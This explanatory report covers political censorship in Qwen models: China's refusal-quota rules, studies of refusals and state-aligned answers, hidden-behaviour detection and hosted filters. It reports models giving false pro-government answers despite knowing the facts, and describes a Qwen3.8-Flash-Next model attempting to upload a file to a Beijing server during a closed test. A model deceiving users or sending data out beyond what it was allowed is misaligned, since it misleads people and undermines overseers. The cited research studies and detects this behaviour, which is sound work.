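- Providers should not use a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful.
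- People who label data for safety need written rules covering the listed risks.
- The service should have a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.
- The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse.
- It should refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, image, history and ethnic groups.

Under the last requirement, a model has to answer many questions about Chinese politics, and its answers have to be acceptable to the authorities. A provider can't pass if its model refuses all such questions, so the rules give providers an incentive to replace refusals with approved answers.

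### From refusals to official narratives

Some Qwen models would look almost uncensored if judged only by how often they refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, the model that wrote Qwen3's cold-start answers, on 10,030 prompts about subjects censored in China. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, most of them about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. DeepSeek's R1, the paper's main subject, refused more. Pan and Xu also found higher refusal rates among Chinese models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, for which they asked nine models, none of them Qwen, 145 political questions. CEIAS gives the rates as 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones.

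A model can answer a question instead of refusing it and still omit or misstate the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected the cultural traditions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there. In one reply, the model wrote that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting those traditions. It occasionally answered the same question truthfully.

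Casademunt and colleagues asked 90 questions ten times each and compared the answers with facts they collected from an OpenAI model and checked with a Google model. Over ten attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated only 26% of the facts. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made no significant difference to its honesty.

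These scores overstate how often Qwen misleads people about China in general. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and picked those that Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately, while limiting the number from each subject. An answer can also lose points for leaving out a fact, even if it isn't slanted. The results are better evidence that Qwen3 sometimes gives false answers despite having learned the facts than evidence of how often it does so.

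Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, followed the change across versions by testing nine models that process images, including Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in 21,708 trials. In most trials they asked the model to describe a sensitive picture, and in some they asked about a person or event by name. Two language models judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the government's account. An answer that called detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centres" would count as promoting that account.

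Across the four Qwen generations, refusals became rarer and state-aligned answers more common. People who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent state-aligned answer gives them no sign of what it omits. The newer models may therefore mislead more people, even though they refuse less often.

The rule against refusing too many questions about China would help explain this trend. Ordinary product development would too, since users dislike refusals, and so would improved language skills, which make it easier to write a fluent official account. The models also differ in size, and Qwen3.5-9B has a different architecture. The researchers turned thinking off for Qwen3.5-9B, so the trend applies only to direct answers.

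### Differences between languages

The problem does not seem to be confined to Chinese, although China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) describes AI experts who dismiss state manipulation roughly on the grounds that it is. Yang, Liu and colleagues did find that Chinese prompts roughly tripled the odds of a state-aligned answer. If a model gave such answers to 10% of English prompts, tripled odds would mean 25% of Chinese prompts. The effect appeared within every model, including the two from outside China.

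Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows a similar pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it endorsed about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Refusals follow a less consistent pattern across languages. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested models with questions about political figures, Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of these refusals may have been honest admissions of ignorance, because the method sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model said it didn't know the person.

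Qwen can repeat the Chinese government's narratives even when the user appears to be outside China. Reporters Without Borders set its test accounts to New York and asked Qwen and two other Chinese chatbots questions in simplified Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that all three kept strictly to official narratives, especially on China's political system.

### Do Qwen models treat all topics equally?

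The Qwen2.5 team wanted answers to treat all topics equally and fairly. The most direct test of this is to change only the country in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, did this with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. One version might be set in Beijing and Shanghai, another in Washington and Atlanta, and a third in two invented cities. Only the cities and the name of the government changed.

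| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The figures in each row are averages. Even if the three other Chinese models had refused every request about China, Qwen3.8 Max would have had to refuse at least 44% for the average to reach 86.1%. The gap between its refusal rates for China and for other countries could be larger or smaller than the group's. The row Qwen2.5-7B shares with a Llama model doesn't show whether the country affected Qwen2.5-7B's refusals.

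The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. That may reflect caution on behalf of users who could be punished there. The same caution could explain some refusals by Chinese models, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 62-point gap.

The four Chinese models refused 41.7% of requests to criticize a government without organizing anyone, and 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of one. If developers wanted only to suppress criticism, the models should have refused the critical requests more often than the supportive ones. Research has found that censors on Chinese social media are similarly concerned with collective action, often leaving harsh criticism up but removing calls to gather.

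The same four models refused less openly in Chinese, where about 23% of their political answers were deflections, such as referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The difference in open refusals between China and other countries shrank to about 20 points, but counting deflections as refusals widened it again.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency also tested Chinese models in *Guided Intelligence*. According to the fact-checking website StopFake, researchers prompted Qwen to reveal its reasoning and found a directive to keep answers about China "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the directive was to be neutral and objective. A model can invent instructions when asked for them, so this doesn't prove that Alibaba wrote such a rule. But if Qwen's answers followed these directives, it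 treated China more favorably than the other countries, which the debiasing criterion appears to forbid.

The two can be reconciled. The same criterion also refers to "widely accepted moral and ethical standards", and a labeller who shares the official view of Taiwan or Xinjiang might consider a critical answer biased. The published wording wouldn't prevent that labeller from marking down the more accurate answer, since truthfulness would count in its favour only if the labeller believed it.

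### Where the political answers come from

One possible source is the pre-training text. *State media control influences large language models* reports that an open-weight model's answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive after additional pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media. It also reports that commercial models gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports this difference for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Neither company is likely to have rewarded pro-Beijing answers, so much of the language effect probably comes from what people are able to publish in Chinese.

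Training text is a weaker explanation for a model's false answers when the model has learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on examples of general honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The share of facts it stated over ten attempts rose from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning can't have taught it those facts, so it must have learned them earlier.

Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made the tested models more truthful. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning may undo censorship training, though better instruction-following could also lead to more honest answers. If the first explanation is right, Alibaba's post-training made fairly superficial changes to the model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge.

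Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such a layer inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a comparison model to reproduce the assistant's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed on 518 other groups of prompts. Questions on politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out from ordinary ones by four to five standard deviations. They did not stand out in a similar comparison between the base and assistant versions of Llama 2.

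This points to Qwen2.5's post-training, but the signal was much weaker than for behaviours that researchers had planted. The result also can't show whether anyone intended the difference, because a model that learned to be careful with controversial subjects in general might process these questions unusually.

A released model's political answers don't show whether they came from supervised fine-tuning or the reward model, since either could produce the same answers. Fine-tuning could include approved replies about Taiwan for the policy to imitate, or labellers could prefer such replies and the reward model could learn that preference. The reward model could also have inherited a political leaning from its base model. Asking the model the same political questions after each training stage would help to separate these sources.

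Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the models can tell criticism from organizing, so confusion between the two doesn't explain their broad refusals. When asked only to classify the requests in Chinese, Qwen3.8 Max was right in all 187 cases used for comparison, and in all 183 under a second wording. The researchers suggest that developers may refuse more than the rules demand because a forbidden answer is worse for them than a needless refusal. Training against other kinds of harm may also have made the models refuse more political requests.

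The remaining source is a filter on the hosted service. The clearest evidence is from *SeekerGym* (2026), a test in which models search for information over several steps. Alibaba Cloud's moderation filter blocked Qwen3-235B at every step on the Wikipedia articles about three former Chinese leaders, Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Nearly 98% of all blocks were on Chinese history. The model scored zero on those three articles, but these scores don't measure what it knew or was willing to write.

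Filters can also block questions with no political purpose. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company because its annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. No model from outside China refused anything. A refusal rate applies only to the service through which a model was tested. Kimi K2.6 refused nothing when the researchers reached it through an intermediary, but Moonshot's own service might have blocked some of the questions.

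The refusal share for Qwen3.8 Max also reflects both the model's behaviour and Alibaba's filter, because Liu, Yu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals.

At least part of Qwen's political behaviour is in the weights, because it appears in downloaded models, where a filter can't explain it. Casademunt and colleagues found false answers in open-weight Qwen3 models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside Qwen3 that it links to Chinese government positions. The Swedish agency found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. People who use Qwen's weights therefore get some of this behaviour even where the Chinese rules don't apply.

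### Added safety measures for Qwen4-Max

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, it announced that it had removed training data aimed at improving the model's skill in cyberattacks but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, according to Stan. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) also reports that Alibaba removed data to limit cyberattacks.

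The launch followed criticism of earlier models. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment.

Rewarding refusals makes a model less likely to use a skill it has, whereas removing the data is meant to keep the skill from developing. Removal could be harder to get around, because no prompt can make a model use knowledge it lacks. But defensive and offensive data can't be fully separated, because a model that can find a flaw in order to fix it has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

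Because the weights are closed, outsiders can test these measures only through a hosted service, where they can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the new training or from a filter.
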